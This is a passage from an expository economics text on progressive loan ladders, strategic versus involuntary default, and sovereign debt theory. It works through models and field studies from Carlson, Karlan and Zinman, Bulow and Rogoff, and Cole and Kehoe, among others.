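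As in the earlier example, the safe option returns 1.4 and the gamble has an even chance of returning 2. Bad risks are again 40 of every 100 firms, but now the other 60 can all choose between the two options. These 60 value money one period later at 0.6 of its present worth. Lenders still need 1.375 back on each unit they lend in the first period. If they lent a full unit, every firm with a choice would gamble, so lenders would refuse to make a loan that large.

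With a first loan of 0.52, the firm makes almost nothing from the safe project, about 0.013, but keeps a future worth 0.296. If it gambles, it has an even chance of getting 0.322 and keeping the same future. Both choices are worth 0.309, so the firm is just willing to choose the safe project. If it repays, it can borrow 0.82 in the second period and a full unit from the third. By then most bad risks have failed, the interest rate has fallen, and the firm's future is valuable enough that it chooses the safe project even without a limit on its loan.

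Martinelli called these limits a substitute for patience. If the same firms valued later money at 0.7 of money now, the first loan could be 0.91 and the second a full unit. If they valued it at less than half, no lender would lend to them. When the riskless interest rate rises, the limits on new firms tighten, so he expected small, young firms to suffer most from tight money. This series of loans differs from the trader's because lenders set every loan, including the largest, so that the firm will behave well on it.

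Albuquerque and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics*, got a similar result without hidden types. An entrepreneur with no money needs a lump sum to set up a project, then working capital every period for stock and wages, among other things. The lender can commit to a long-term plan, but the entrepreneur can run off with the working capital at any time. So the lender can safely provide working capital only up to the value of the entrepreneur's claim on the project, which is the project's value minus the long-term debt.

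In an invented example, interest is 10% and setting up the project costs 46. Working capital earns 12% a year on top of interest, up to a limit of 100, so the project at full size makes 12 a year and is worth 120. If the lender financed it at full size immediately, the entrepreneur's claim would be worth 120 − 46 = 74, less than the entrepreneur would get by defaulting and keeping the 100 of working capital.

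The lender starts with 62 of working capital instead. The project is worth less this way, about 108, because it takes time to reach full size. Subtracting the long-term debt of 46 leaves the entrepreneur a claim of 62, equal to the working capital the entrepreneur could steal. In the years that follow, all the profit goes towards the long-term debt. The entrepreneur's claim grows at the rate of interest because the rewards are getting closer, so the working capital can grow with it, to 68, 75, 83, 91 and finally 100. Meanwhile the long-term debt falls from 46 to 20. Once the project reaches full size, the entrepreneur can start taking 10 a year.

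The timing of the payments helps prevent default. Albuquerque and Hopenhayn found that any other schedule would either cause a default or require a smaller initial debt. Projects can carry more debt at the start if they have better prospects or if their owners have less to gain by defaulting. Clementi and Hopenhayn (2002), in *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics*, found that when the problem is what the lender can't observe, the best long-term contract similarly includes borrowing limits that relax as the borrower's claim on future income grows.

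A poor household, unlike the assumed entrepreneur, can't live on nothing for five years. Dasgupta and Mookherjee studied whether growing loans would still work for a borrower who needs to eat in the meantime. In their model, the borrower can save and invest on her own, and the lender knows everything about her. Besides money, the lender provides something that makes her more productive, such as training or a way to reach customers. If she defaults, she loses both the loans and the help.

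Lending requires some penalty for default beyond the loss of credit, though it can be mild. Without one, Bulow and Rogoff's argument against reputation applies, and no lending is possible. Suppose losing the lender's help would cost the borrower 2 a year for ever, starting at once, and her discount factor is again 0.9. The loss is worth 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, so in the long run she will repay a debt of up to 20. Interest in the model is about 11%, which exactly offsets her impatience, so the largest loan is 18.

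If she starts out poor, she would need to borrow more than 18 to invest as much as her business could profitably use, and she would default on a loan that big. Under the best contract, she borrows less. She invests what she can, her wealth grows, and the next loan is a little larger. Her spending also rises. The loans approach 18 but never reach it, and she never defaults.

Greater wealth would leave the borrower better off after a default, but it adds even more to the value of staying with the lender, so the lender can safely offer her a larger loan. Her business grows faster with the lender's help, so when staying and defaulting are equally attractive, staying must mean spending less now and more later. An extra unit of money matters more to her when she is spending less, so it is worth more to her if she stays.

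When the model includes shocks to productivity, bad luck can reverse the process, and a borrower's wealth can keep falling while the trouble lasts. The result also assumes that no other lender will lend to a defaulter and that the lender keeps to its side of the plan. Dasgupta and Mookherjee thought the second assumption reasonable for large institutions with reputations of their own. They pointed to other models in which neither side can commit and poor borrowers end up in debt traps.

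### Starting again with another lender

In many places, a borrower who defaults can go to another lender who doesn't know about the default. Ghosh and Ray (2016), in *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets*, studied markets with many lenders and no shared credit histories. Some borrowers are "natural defaulters", who never repay. If there are enough of them, lenders give every new borrower a low credit limit and perhaps a higher interest rate. A borrower who defaults has to start again on those terms, which can be enough to keep everyone but the natural defaulters repaying.

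Small first loans can deter default even when the lender learns nothing about the borrower from them, but the penalty has to be large. Someone who gains 10 from each repaid loan of 100 could keep 110 by defaulting. If the first loans from a new lender were half the usual size, the defaulter would lose 5 in gains on each one. It would take 22 such loans to cancel the profit from the default, and more if the borrower discounted the future.

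Natural defaulters cause losses, but they also give lenders a reason to distrust newcomers. Without them, a lender might attract customers by offering large first loans, and a defaulter would lose nothing by starting again. Ghosh and Ray found that when there are too few natural defaulters to sustain the tight limits on newcomers' loans, lenders may also have to turn some borrowers away at random, so that a defaulter can't be sure of finding another lender.

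Egli (2004) found in *Progressive Lending as an Enforcement Mechanism in Microfinance Programs* that lenders have a strong tendency to split projects into stages, because a lender that finances a project this way always has something left to withhold. It may even be necessary to carry out the less productive parts first, which is inefficient but keeps the borrower under pressure to repay in order to reach the best part. Dasgupta and Mookherjee highlighted another of Egli's results, that a bad borrower may pose as a good one to get a larger loan and then default on it with certainty, which is close to the trader's case.

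*Microfinance and dynamic incentives* (Shapiro, 2015) reaches the most pessimistic result. In its model, lenders don't know how much each borrower values future loans, and they offer better terms as default becomes less likely. The model has many equilibria, which are patterns of lending and repayment in which nobody gains by acting differently. In all but one of them, every borrower eventually defaults, including the most patient. Letting people borrow from several lenders at once doesn't change the pattern much. One explanation for the defaults is that a lender offers better loans as it grows more confident in a borrower, and better loans also give the borrower more to gain by defaulting.

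Dasgupta and Mookherjee objected that models with hidden types necessarily produce defaults, whereas real microfinance lenders report repayment rates close to 100%. Worldwide, less than 10% of these lenders' portfolios is more than 30 days overdue. The objection is fair against a model in which nearly everyone defaults, but weaker against the trader's example. There, 40% of borrowers eventually default, but 460 of the 500 loans are repaid and the lender loses less than 9% of the money it lends. A lender with many new customers would report even better figures, because few of them would have reached the largest loans. A high overall repayment rate is therefore consistent with both accounts. Default rates by loan size, especially for the largest loans, would be better evidence.

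## What happened when lenders raised loan sizes

In the trader's example, every borrower repaid four loans and the opportunistic ones defaulted on the fifth. To test whether real borrowers do this, researchers need a lender that tracks each customer across loans and sometimes lends similar people different amounts. A digital lender in Africa that has made loans by mobile phone since 2015 nearly meets these conditions. Stacy Carlson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed its records in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*.

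The lender had few ways to make customers repay. Its loans were too small to justify going to court, it never met its customers, and most of them had no bank credit to lose if it reported them. So it relied on the promise of future loans. The typical first loan was $10, with a fee of 8%, due in three weekly installments. Customers who paid enough installments on time qualified for a larger loan. Those who paid late qualified only for the same size or a smaller one, and those who defaulted could never borrow from this lender again. The average loan rose from just under $10 for the first loan to $25 for the fifth and $45 for the tenth. The largest loan size was $500, but no customer reached it. Customers knew that paying on time would help them qualify for larger loans, but the lender didn't tell them how large or how soon.

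Carlson focused on 85,000 borrowers and the 340,000 loans they took out between March 2015 and July 2016. About 14% of first loans ended in default, against 6% of later ones and 9% of all loans. Yet half of the borrowers eventually defaulted, because most people kept borrowing and every new loan was another chance to default. At those rates, someone who takes ten loans has about a 51% chance of defaulting at some point.

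In 76% of the defaults, the borrower had repaid nothing. Carlson took this as a sign that many defaulters had decided to keep the money, since people struggling with the schedule would probably have paid something first. The evidence is only suggestive, because installments were weekly and a borrower who fell ill or lost a job in the first few days would also have paid nothing.

Default rates dropped sharply between the first loan and the second, rose over the next several loans and then fell steadily, whereas in the trader's example all the defaults come at the top of the ladder. These rates don't isolate the effect of loan size either. Many of the riskiest borrowers have gone by the tenth loan, as in Diamond's model, so a low default rate there may mean only that safer borrowers are left. To separate the effect of loan size from this sorting, Carlson looked for occasions when the lender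 gave similar borrowers different amounts.

### Doubling the first loan and doubling the second

The first opportunity to measure the effect of loan size came in late 2015 and early 2016. The lender's software gave each applicant a risk score based on data from their phone, such as call records and mobile payments. Applicants who scored above a cutoff got $10. Those below it could apply again for a smaller loan, usually $5. People just above and just below the cutoff were almost equally risky, so a sudden jump in defaults at the cutoff would have to come from loan size.

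Doubling the first loan to $10 raised the default rate on it by 6.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The average default rate for new borrowers was 17.7%. This jump in defaults disappeared in a later period when nearly everyone started with $10, and returned when the lender brought back the two sizes. But the larger first loan had no clear effect on whether a borrower eventually defaulted. Borrowers who started with $10 took out about one fewer loan on average, so the larger loan seems to have brought forward defaults that would have happened anyway.

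To study second loans, Carlson used a temporary change in the rule for moving from $10 to $20. Customers normally had to pay a certain share of their installments on time to qualify. In November 2015 and again in March 2016, the lender lowered that share by 25 percentage points for about a month, without telling anyone. Customers who had fallen somewhat short of the usual standard got $20 if they applied during those periods and another $10 loan if they applied between them. To account for other differences in those months, Carlson compared the change in their default rates with the change among customers who had always qualified for $20.

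| Change | Average default rate on that loan | Effect on that loan | Effect on eventual default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loan of $10 instead of $5 | 17.7% | up 6.1 to 8.2 points | no clear change |
| Second loan of $20 instead of $10 | 5.0% | down 2.9 points | up 8.6 points, from an average of 50.9% |

Customers who got a larger second loan were less likely to default on it, even though it was harder to repay, but they were more likely to default eventually. For every 1,000 of these customers, the larger loan prevented about 29 defaults on the second loan and led to about 115 more on later loans, a net increase of 86.

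Carlson argues that customers who didn't know the ladder guessed at it from their own loans. Those who went from $10 to $20 expected further increases and repaid to get them, while those who got $10 twice had less reason to expect larger loans. The trader would have behaved the same way, since she repays only while she expects larger loans. A larger first loan gives new customers more to repay, but they can't tell from it how fast later loans will grow because they have no previous loan to compare it with.

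The fall in defaults on second loans came from customers who took their second loan within a day of repaying the first, as most did. Moving up to $20 reduced their defaults by about five percentage points but made no measurable difference among slower borrowers. Across the whole sample, 72% of borrowers who on average took a new loan within a day of repaying the old one eventually defaulted, compared with 34% of the others. These borrowers may have been repaying small loans to qualify for larger ones on which they planned to default. Carlson pointed out that some may instead need a larger sum for a business or a household expense and have little use for the small loans that come first.

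The drop in defaults on second loans is better evidence of strategic behaviour than the rise in eventual default. A larger debt can't be easier to repay than a smaller one, so the borrowers must have been responding to what they hoped to get later. Eventual default may have risen because some customers who moved up early wanted to repay their larger loans but couldn't. These customers had just paid some installments late, and the lender was now giving them larger loans sooner than it normally would.

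Carlson also built a model in which each borrower compares defaulting now with defaulting one loan later. It explains the second-loan result but does not easily explain the first-loan result. If new customers had correctly guessed how fast loans would grow, borrowers of middling productivity should have been less likely to default on $10 than on $5. They may have expected slower growth, earned less from the money than the model assumed, or misunderstood the interest rate.

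In a simulation based on this model, starting with a smaller loan reduces the lender's losses on first loans, but its total profit is highest when it starts at $10 and makes each loan about 49% larger than the last. The lender's actual loan sizes were close to this, growing by about 50% at each step. The most profitable sequence of loans therefore has more defaults than some less profitable ones. A lender that charges an 11% fee on a four-week loan can still profit when many customers default.

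The study was later published in *Management Science*, with a second author, as *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?* (Carlson and Nguyen, 2025). Carlson and Nguyen reported the same opposite effects for new and repeat borrowers and recommended that lenders adapt their ladders to the borrower's experience. The abstract emphasizes that larger increases make experienced borrowers more likely to repay, but omits the rise in eventual default reported in the 2018 version. A lender would probably make its ladder steeper if it read only about the next repayment, but would be more hesitant if it also read about eventual defaults.

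Studies of other lenders that Carlson reviewed found both effects. Adams and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 on an American subprime car loan raised the probability of default by 16%. In Mexico, De Giorgi and colleagues found that an additional credit card, with a limit of about $1,000, raised default by 34%. But Dobbie and Skiba found that lending American payday borrowers an extra $50 made them 17 to 33% less likely to default. Payday borrowers usually take one loan after another, as the African lender's repeat customers do, and Dobbie and Skiba suggested that these borrowers repay larger loans to keep a larger credit line.

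New borrowers are a problem for lenders even when the loans don't grow. Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards*, studied a Mexican credit card that accounted for 15% of all first-time formal loans in the country. New borrowers defaulted at high rates, and it was hard to predict which ones would default from the data available beforehand. The lender had to learn this by lending to them, which is a good reason to keep the first loan small.

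### Promises about the next loan

Changing the size of a loan changes both what the borrower owes and what they expect to borrow later, so it is hard to tell which affects repayment. A promise about the next loan does not change the current debt. If the promise changes repayment, it must be because the borrower values future credit.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, tested such a promise with a large South African lender. According to their entry in a trial registry, in the summer of 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients who had repaid well and offered each a loan at a randomly chosen interest rate. Some who accepted then learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. The lender also promised randomly chosen borrowers a better rate on future loans if they repaid this one. The researchers could then compare people who had accepted the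 same offer and owed the same amount but had different reasons to stay on good terms with the lender.

Promising borrowers a discount of one percentage point on their next loan reduced defaults by 13 to 21%, according to Carlson's summary of the results. The promise gave borrowers no money before the debt was due, so those whose defaults it prevented must have been able to find the money once they had a better reason to, whether by cutting other spending, working more or taking fewer risks. The reduction is therefore a rough minimum for the share of defaults that depended on borrowers' choices, since a more generous promise might have prevented more. The remaining 79 to 87% isn't a measure of inability to pay, because it includes anyone who could have paid but found the discount too small to bother with.

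More recent evidence from China is consistent with this. In a large field experiment, described in *Gender Differences in Reactions to Enforcement Mechanisms*, Bao and Huang (2023) sent messages to borrowers from one of the country's largest online lenders. Telling borrowers that future loans would be cheaper if they paid, or more expensive if they didn't, reduced the share of loans that became overdue. But an overdue loan isn't yet a default, and the messages may have worked partly as reminders.

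The same motive can weaken when borrowers lose confidence in the lender. Breza, whose work Carlson also summarized, found that defaults rose in India when people began to doubt whether their microfinance lender would survive. The borrowers still owed the same amount, but they had less reason to expect another loan if they repaid.

Promises and threats also work only on people the lender can recognize. In rural Malawi, a farmer who had defaulted could apply again under another name, because lenders could not reliably identify people. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012) describes a trial in which randomly chosen loan applicants were fingerprinted. The fingerprints allowed a lender to turn away a past defaulter and offer better terms to someone who had repaid. The trial involved 3,206 paprika farmers in 214 farming clubs, according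 to J-PAL's *Borrower Responses to Fingerprinting for Loan Enforcement in Malawi*.

Fingerprinting greatly raised repayment among the farmers who had looked most likely to default but had no effect on the others. Giné and colleagues traced the improvement to two changes in the high-risk group. These farmers took smaller loans when they knew the lender could identify them later, and they were less likely to divert fertilizer bought with the loan away from the paprika crop. Both changes happened before repayment was due, so the threat of losing future credit had improved how people borrowed and farmed as well as whether they paid. In this respect, the farmers were more like the careful firms in Diamond's model than the trader, whose only decision is whether to repay.

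### When lenders do not carry out the threat

A lender may also know who has defaulted and lend to them anyway. For years, a microfinance institution in north-west Pakistan didn't strictly enforce its rule that nobody in a borrowing group could get another loan until the whole group had repaid. Kurosaki and Khan (2011), in *Vulnerability of Microfinance to Strategic Default and Covariate Shocks*, followed 2,945 of its borrowers between 1998 and 2007. Of the 2,275 who borrowed under the old system, 50.8% defaulted. Even those who repaid in full were about 100 days late on the average installment.

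Kurosaki and Khan argued that the group rule, which was meant to make neighbours help each other repay, had the opposite effect when enforcement was weak. Suppose two neighbours each owe 100 and each values future loans at 180. Either would repay if she had borrowed alone. If one can't pay, the other can be sure of keeping her access to credit only by paying both debts, and 200 is more than that access is worth to her. If she pays only her own 100, the lender may still cut off her credit. If she thinks the chance of that is one in two, paying 100 gives her an expected benefit of only 90, half of 180. She does better to default too, although she has the money, so her neighbour's inability to pay has led to a strategic default.

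The records fit this account. When one group member fell behind on an installment, the others tended to fall behind too, more than shared local misfortunes such as a bad harvest could explain. Kurosaki and Khan also considered rival explanations, in which group lending works by grouping borrowers with similar risks. Under those explanations, a better-run system would have fewer defaults but a stronger correlation between group members' repayments. In the model with strategic default, that correlation would be weaker, and the data were more consistent with this.

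In January 2005, after more than a year without making new loans, the institution resumed lending and enforced its rules. None of the 670 borrowers under the new system defaulted. In October 2005, an earthquake killed at least 73,000 people in the region. These borrowers lived between 40 and 110 kilometres from its epicentre, but it had only a marginal effect on how late they paid.

Enforcement may not explain the whole change, because the institution had changed nearly everything else too. The average loan fell from about $270 to $150. Most borrowers now had a year to repay, whereas the most common loan had previously run for 19 months and many had run for 31. Fees were due at the start, every borrower had an identity record, and villages with poor repayment could lose development projects. The smaller loans alone could have made a large difference. For a borrower who could not borrow elsewhere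 after defaulting, halving the debt does as much to make repayment worthwhile as doubling the value of future credit. Because the institution reduced loan sizes at the same time as it made the threat credible, we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

### Lending to strangers on the internet

Strangers lend each other money on a Reddit forum called borrow. A typical loan is $250 for less than a month at 20% interest. Lenders often know the borrower's real name, but the site forbids them to publish it and the sums are too small for a lawsuit. They can only respond to a default by announcing it next to the borrower's username. Even so, *Identifying the Mechanisms of Extralegal Enforcement* (Buchak, 2017) found that borrowers repaid more than 90% of the loans.

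Buchak wanted to know whether borrowers repaid to protect their social standing on the site or to keep their access to loans. Standing was fairly easy to measure, since users vote on each other's comments and everyone can see how old an account is. Buchak measured the value of future loans using the borrowers' explanations of why they needed money. Someone short of money for groceries or bills will probably need another loan, but someone who needs money "until I start work" may not. Software trained on these explanations predicted who would borrow again.

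The prospect of future loans mattered much more than social standing. Lenders were more willing to lend to people who seemed likely to need another loan, so a chronic shortage of money, which would normally count against an applicant, could help. Eaton and Gersovitz's country with unstable income was likewise the safer borrower because it needed credit more. Losing access to loans was also a real penalty, since a borrower who defaulted had less than a 5% chance of getting another loan under the same username.

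This evidence is less direct than a randomized trial. Buchak inferred what makes people repay largely from whom lenders chose to fund, assuming that lenders seek the best expected return and judge it well. The high repayment rate suggests that they usually do. More important for loan ladders, Buchak also assumed that borrowers either act in good faith or never intend to repay, and treated a single repayment as proof of good faith. The trader would therefore count as a good-faith borrower once she repaid her first loan. This assumption fits someone who wants to take $250 and disappear, but it excludes anyone who would patiently repay small loans before defaulting on a larger one.

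Fraud investigators use the term "bust-out" for a scheme in which someone builds up credit by paying reliably, uses all of it in a short time and abandons the debt. Unlike the trader, who decides loan by loan, the fraudster plans the default from the beginning. To the lender, the fraudster's early record looks the same as a good customer's.

Borrowers may not even need to build the record themselves. Buchak noted that people can buy used Reddit accounts with a history of activity. Opening a new account is free, so a defaulter can always start again, but lenders are wary of accounts with no history. Buchak concluded that anonymous lending can survive as long as starting again carries some penalty. A defaulter who buys a used account can avoid that penalty for the price of the account. If that price is less than the buyer can borrow with the account and keep, the account's history no longer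 protects the lender.

### Borrowers who want to repay and can't

The main objection to all of this is that most people who default do so because they ran out of money rather than by choice. Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues argue in *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* that many users of digital credit in Africa, the kind of lending Carlson studied, default because of temporary setbacks. They have tested letting defaulters borrow again.

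Pawnshops offer a good check on whether borrowers default strategically, because a customer who doesn't repay loses an item worth more than the loan, such as jewellery. In the trial reported in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), 44% of ordinary loans still ended in default, though borrowers had earlier put their chance of recovering the item at 92% on average. Few borrowers chose to pay in regular installments when they had the option, but when the lender required it, defaults and borrowers' costs both fell substantially. These borrowers had meant to repay but were far too optimistic about doing so, and a stricter schedule helped them.

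Some borrowers are less optimistic. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* cites for comparison a study of American payday borrowers by Allcott and colleagues, in which only 3% of loans ended in default. Those borrowers underestimated how often they would borrow again by just four percentage points.

*Are Borrowers Paid to Repay* reports an experiment in which an online lender in Indonesia moved some due dates to after the borrower's payday. This gave people more cash on the due date without adding to what they would gain by repaying. It was nearly the opposite of the South African experiment, where the promise gave people a better reason to repay but no money. Borrowers whose due dates were moved were more likely to repay, especially those with low credit ratings or overdue loans in the past, who were the most likely to be short of cash. The effect was also stronger for small loans than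 for large ones. Borrowers evidently respond both to having a reason to repay and to having the money, so a lender can't tell from a missed payment alone which was lacking.

A loan ladder can itself cause people to run out of money. In *Liquidity defaults and progressive lending in microfinance*, Cecchi, Koster and Lensink (2021) invited 271 clients of a Bolivian microfinance institution to play a borrowing game over several rounds. For some players, the borrowing limit rose from round to round. Once the limit no longer held them back, these players defaulted more often because they couldn't repay than players who had never been on a ladder. The researchers speculated that people treated the limit as a hint about how much to borrow, so a higher limit led them to ask for more than they could handle. A game can't reproduce the pressures of a real debt, but this explanation shows how growing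 loans could cause unplanned defaults, and it could account for some of the later defaults among Carlson's borrowers.

Even with good data, the share of defaults counted as strategic depends on how researchers classify defaults with more than one cause. In Ganong and Noel's study of American mortgages, the share is 6% if it includes only borrowers who would have defaulted without any misfortune. It is 30% if it also includes those who defaulted after a bad event but would have kept paying had the house been worth more than the loan. The borrowers in this second group did lose income, but they might have found the money if they'd had more to lose by defaulting. A lender deciding how much to lend has to consider both groups, because a larger debt gives both more reason to stop paying.

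People who borrow $20 by phone also have less to lose than homeowners. A defaulter in Carlson's study lost only the chance to borrow again from one lender, and three-quarters of the customers it surveyed also used other digital lenders. Strategic default should therefore be more common among these borrowers, though no one has measured the share of digital loan defaults that are strategic as carefully as Ganong and Noel did for mortgages.

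The objection is probably right about the typical default, but it can't explain why people in Carlson's study became less likely to default when their second loan was larger, or why a discount on a future loan reduced defaults in South Africa. In both cases, borrowers who would otherwise have defaulted found the money to repay. The evidence is weaker for the trader's last step, in which a borrower who could repay a large loan decides to keep the money. Carlson's borrowers eventually defaulted more often when their loans grew faster, but larger loans would have that effect whether or not borrowers were trying to repay.

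### Trials of 2025 and 2026

Some lenders have tried slowing new borrowers down. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Positive Friction Report* (2025) describes an experiment at Pezesha, a lender that wanted to reach riskier customers. Pezesha accepted people with lower credit scores and incomes and asked for less paperwork about their businesses. For a randomly chosen part of the group, it also added steps that made borrowing slightly slower and less easy. First-time borrowers who went through these steps repaid better than those who didn't, and among women the default rate was 20% lower, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. If a larger trial confirms the result, it would support the view that some first-loan defaults come from hasty borrowing, which the promise of a bigger loan would not prevent.

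The closest test of a loan ladder has been under way in India. Pulak Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effects of dynamic repayment incentives on loan performance*, registered a trial with a large online lender that planned to enrol about 1,500 borrowers a month between September 2024 and February 2025. A randomly chosen half would learn that repaying on time automatically qualified them for a loan three times as large. The others would learn that they could qualify for a loan 1.1 times as large. In a related trial, *Estimating the effects of providing information about default costs and repayment benefits*, borrowers would learn how a default could damage their credit record and what they might gain by paying on time.

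Ghosh and colleagues have posted no results in the registry. Their design avoids a problem in Carlson's study, where the lender kept its schedule of loan sizes secret and researchers had to guess what borrowers expected. In Ghosh's study, everyone knows what the next loan will be, and both groups have the same current debt. If strategic borrowers are common, the promise of a loan three times as large should improve repayment noticeably, as the larger second loan did in Africa.

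However, the outcomes that Ghosh and colleagues registered concern repayment of the current loan. High repayment could mean that borrowers have become more reliable or that they are waiting to default on a larger loan. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to follow the same people until the larger loan falls due.

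## What changes when the borrower no longer needs the lender

The experiments with digital loans changed what people owed or what they could hope to borrow next, but not their outside option. In the first worked example, the continuation value was 220, the outside option was 0 and interest was 10%, so the borrower would repay a loan of up to 200. If the outside option rises to 55, perhaps because a new lender that doesn't check records has opened nearby, the borrower will pay back at most 220 − 55 = 165, including interest. The largest loan it will repay therefore falls to 165 ÷ 1.1 = 150.

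A new applicant gets a smaller loan. But a borrower that already has a loan of 200 owes 220 and now gains 55 by defaulting, even though its character and record haven't changed. Another borrower with an equally clean record and a loan of 140 will keep repaying.

A lender that notices in time can limit its loss. The borrower will still pay 165 of the 220 it owes, so a lender that forgives the other 55 gets three-quarters of its money instead of nothing. The quarter it gives up is called a haircut, the share of a debt's value that creditors lose in a default or restructuring.

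Sometimes the borrower's outside option is only a chance that lenders will lend to it again after a default. Suppose the 220 is the present value of gaining 20 a year for ever, starting at once. A one in thirty chance of readmission each year is then worth 55 to a defaulter. A one in ten chance is worth 110 and lowers the largest safe loan to 100, although the average defaulter would still spend ten years without credit. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) models government default with this kind of chance, and the country returns to the market free of debt. While it is shut out, the country also loses some of its output, which makes the outside option worse and gives it more reason to repay.

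### Defaulting first and saving afterwards

In these examples the outside option came from elsewhere, but Bulow and Rogoff argued in *Sovereign Debt* (1988; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989) that a country can create its own with the money it owes.

The country in the earlier example had income that alternated between 80 in lean years and 120 in good ones. It couldn't save, so it borrowed 8 in each lean year and repaid 8.8 in the next good year. If it can deposit money abroad at the same 10% interest, it can refuse to pay the 8.8 in a good year and deposit 7.3 instead. A year later the deposit has grown to 8, as much as the loan would have provided. The country consumes 88 in lean years, as before, but 112.7 in good years instead of 111.2, and it never needs to borrow again.

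The country with wider swings in income can do the same thing on a larger scale. In every good year, it can deposit 40 instead of repaying the 48.4 it owes, which leaves it an extra 8.4. Informed lenders would therefore lend nothing to either country.

A deposit is enough here only because good and lean years alternate. If they came at random, a run of lean years would use up the money. Bulow and Rogoff's country therefore buys insurance, paying the seller today in return for a payout next year if things go badly. The country never owes the seller anything, so even a notorious defaulter can find someone willing to sell.

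Suppose good and lean years are equally likely, whatever happened the year before. The country has an understanding with its lenders that it pays them 10 in good years and receives 10 in lean years, so the lenders break even on average. Its satisfaction is again the logarithm of its consumption, and it values next year's satisfaction 0.85 times as much as this year's. If a default cut it off from all finance, the country would be just willing to pay, because paying 10 in a good year lowers its satisfaction by 0.087 and the future benefit of keeping the arrangement is also 0.087.

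Bulow and Rogoff's argument then runs as follows:

1. Find the date at which the present value of what the country still has to pay, minus what it will receive, is highest. In this example it is any good year. The country is due to pay 10 now, and its later payments and receipts cancel out on average.
2. Default on that date and keep the 10.
3. Spend 9.09 of it on a contract that pays 20 next year if the year is lean and nothing if it is good. The seller expects to pay out 10 on average, which at 10% interest is worth 9.09 today.
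4. Buy the same contract again every year. In a lean year the 20 arrives and 9.09 of it goes on the next contract.

| Year | Income | Consumption if it honours the debt | Consumption after the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 110 | 110.9 |
| Lean | 80 | 90 | 90.9 |

Whatever happens, the country is better off by 0.91 every year, starting immediately and continuing forever. Those gains are worth 10 today, which equals the debt it refused to pay.

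When a country defaults matters because defaulting too early means giving up loans it would still have received. Once its debt has peaked, the country would on balance only be paying lenders, and it can use that money to insure itself instead.

The general proof compares the debt with the market value of all the country's future income. Suppose the debt peaks at 5% of that value. Bulow and Rogoff showed that a country that defaults at this point can copy every feature of the old arrangement and, from the next year on, keep an extra 5% of its income. The same holds for any percentage above zero, so a reputation for repayment cannot support any debt. The proof applies whatever the country's tastes, as long as it prefers more to less.

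It does need several other assumptions. The country is too small to affect world interest rates, and lenders compete for its business. Foreign banks and insurers accept a defaulter's money and keep their promises, because courts in their own countries enforce them. The old creditors can't seize that money. Everyone can see the country's income, and contracts can depend on it. The country's future income has a finite value at the going interest rate, which rules out repaying old loans with new ones forever.

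Bulow and Rogoff thought that relaxing most of these assumptions would make little difference. If contracts can't depend on a country's own harvest, they can still depend on commodity prices or on events elsewhere that tend to move with it. If the current lenders offer a service that others can't, the country will repay up to the cost of switching, which Bulow and Rogoff thought was small compared with most countries' debts. They only conjectured that the result would hold for a country that knows things about its own economy that lenders don't.

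In their view, lending to governments depends on the threat of sanctions. If creditors can impose a loss of 2 a year, starting at once, a government can borrow up to 22 at 10% interest, and a perfect repayment record doesn't raise that limit. They argued that a defaulter can't safely keep its money in a foreign bank, because its creditors would take it. They also pointed out that if reputation were what mattered, lenders would be just as happy to have disputes heard in the debtor's courts as in their own.

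The evidence for sanctions is not strong either. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, wrote that creditors sometimes used force or sanctions in the nineteenth century, but that there was little evidence of this in the twentieth. Eichengreen and Portes found that lenders and their governments were very reluctant to interfere with a debtor's trade. If both sanctions and reputation are too weak, it is hard to see why anyone lends to governments. The replies to Bulow and Rogoff each change one of their assumptions.

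### A reputation for more than repaying debts

Cole and Kehoe assumed that a government could default and still save abroad on the same terms as everyone else. They agreed that it would then have no reason to repay if default damaged only its reputation with lenders, which they called a partial reputation. But a government also makes promises to oil companies, its own citizens and its allies. If its reputation is general, breaking one promise makes people doubt the others, which can give it a reason to repay.

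Suppose workers produce 150 a year for a government that has promised to pay them 120 at the end of each year, so the government keeps 30. If it cheats them, it also keeps the 120, but nobody works for it again. At 10% interest, the 30 a year it would lose from next year on is worth 300, which is 180 more than it would gain by cheating. If workers would also leave after a default on the foreign debt, the government will repay up to 180 to keep them, and lenders can safely lend about 164. If the workers' pay were 135, the government would keep only 15 a year. That income would be worth 150, only 15 more than the government could gain by cheating, and the largest safe loan would be about 14.

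The other relationship has to last. A second group of foreign bankers adds nothing, because the government owes twice as much and loses twice as much by defaulting. A joint project that will one day be finished, such as a space station, doesn't help either, because the partners' goodwill loses value as the end approaches. Cole and Kehoe showed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* that with a lasting relationship and enough patience, a government can borrow as much as if it were bound to repay.

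But workers might reason that a government which cheats foreign bankers will still pay its own people. If so, the debt that lenders can safely offer falls back to zero. To solve this, Cole and Kehoe added a tiny chance that the government is honest and hates breaking any promise, much like the committed borrower of the earlier models. A default then proves that the government isn't honest, so workers expect it to cheat them next. An ordinary government therefore keeps all its promises until close to the end of the game.

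Cole and Kehoe gave Peru as an example. President Alan García took office in 1985, limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Money was leaving the country faster, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurers. Cole and Kehoe thought investors had lost faith in the government's respect for property in general. But García broke his word to the oil companies directly, so the episode can't show that the default alone would have frightened investors.

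Bulow and Rogoff had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that fear of a trade war could support some debt, but said the losses from such a war would set the limit, and a record of repaying loans would add nothing. The two pairs agree that what a government would lose elsewhere determines how much it can borrow. The distinction between a sanction and a reputation still matters, because somebody has to carry out a sanction, often at some loss to themselves, whereas a reputation disappears as soon as people change their minds. A lender relying on reputation would want to know how the borrower treats everyone else and would need to watch how much those relationships are worth, since the safe loan in the example fell from 164 to 14 without any change in the credit market.

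### Who would sell the insurance?

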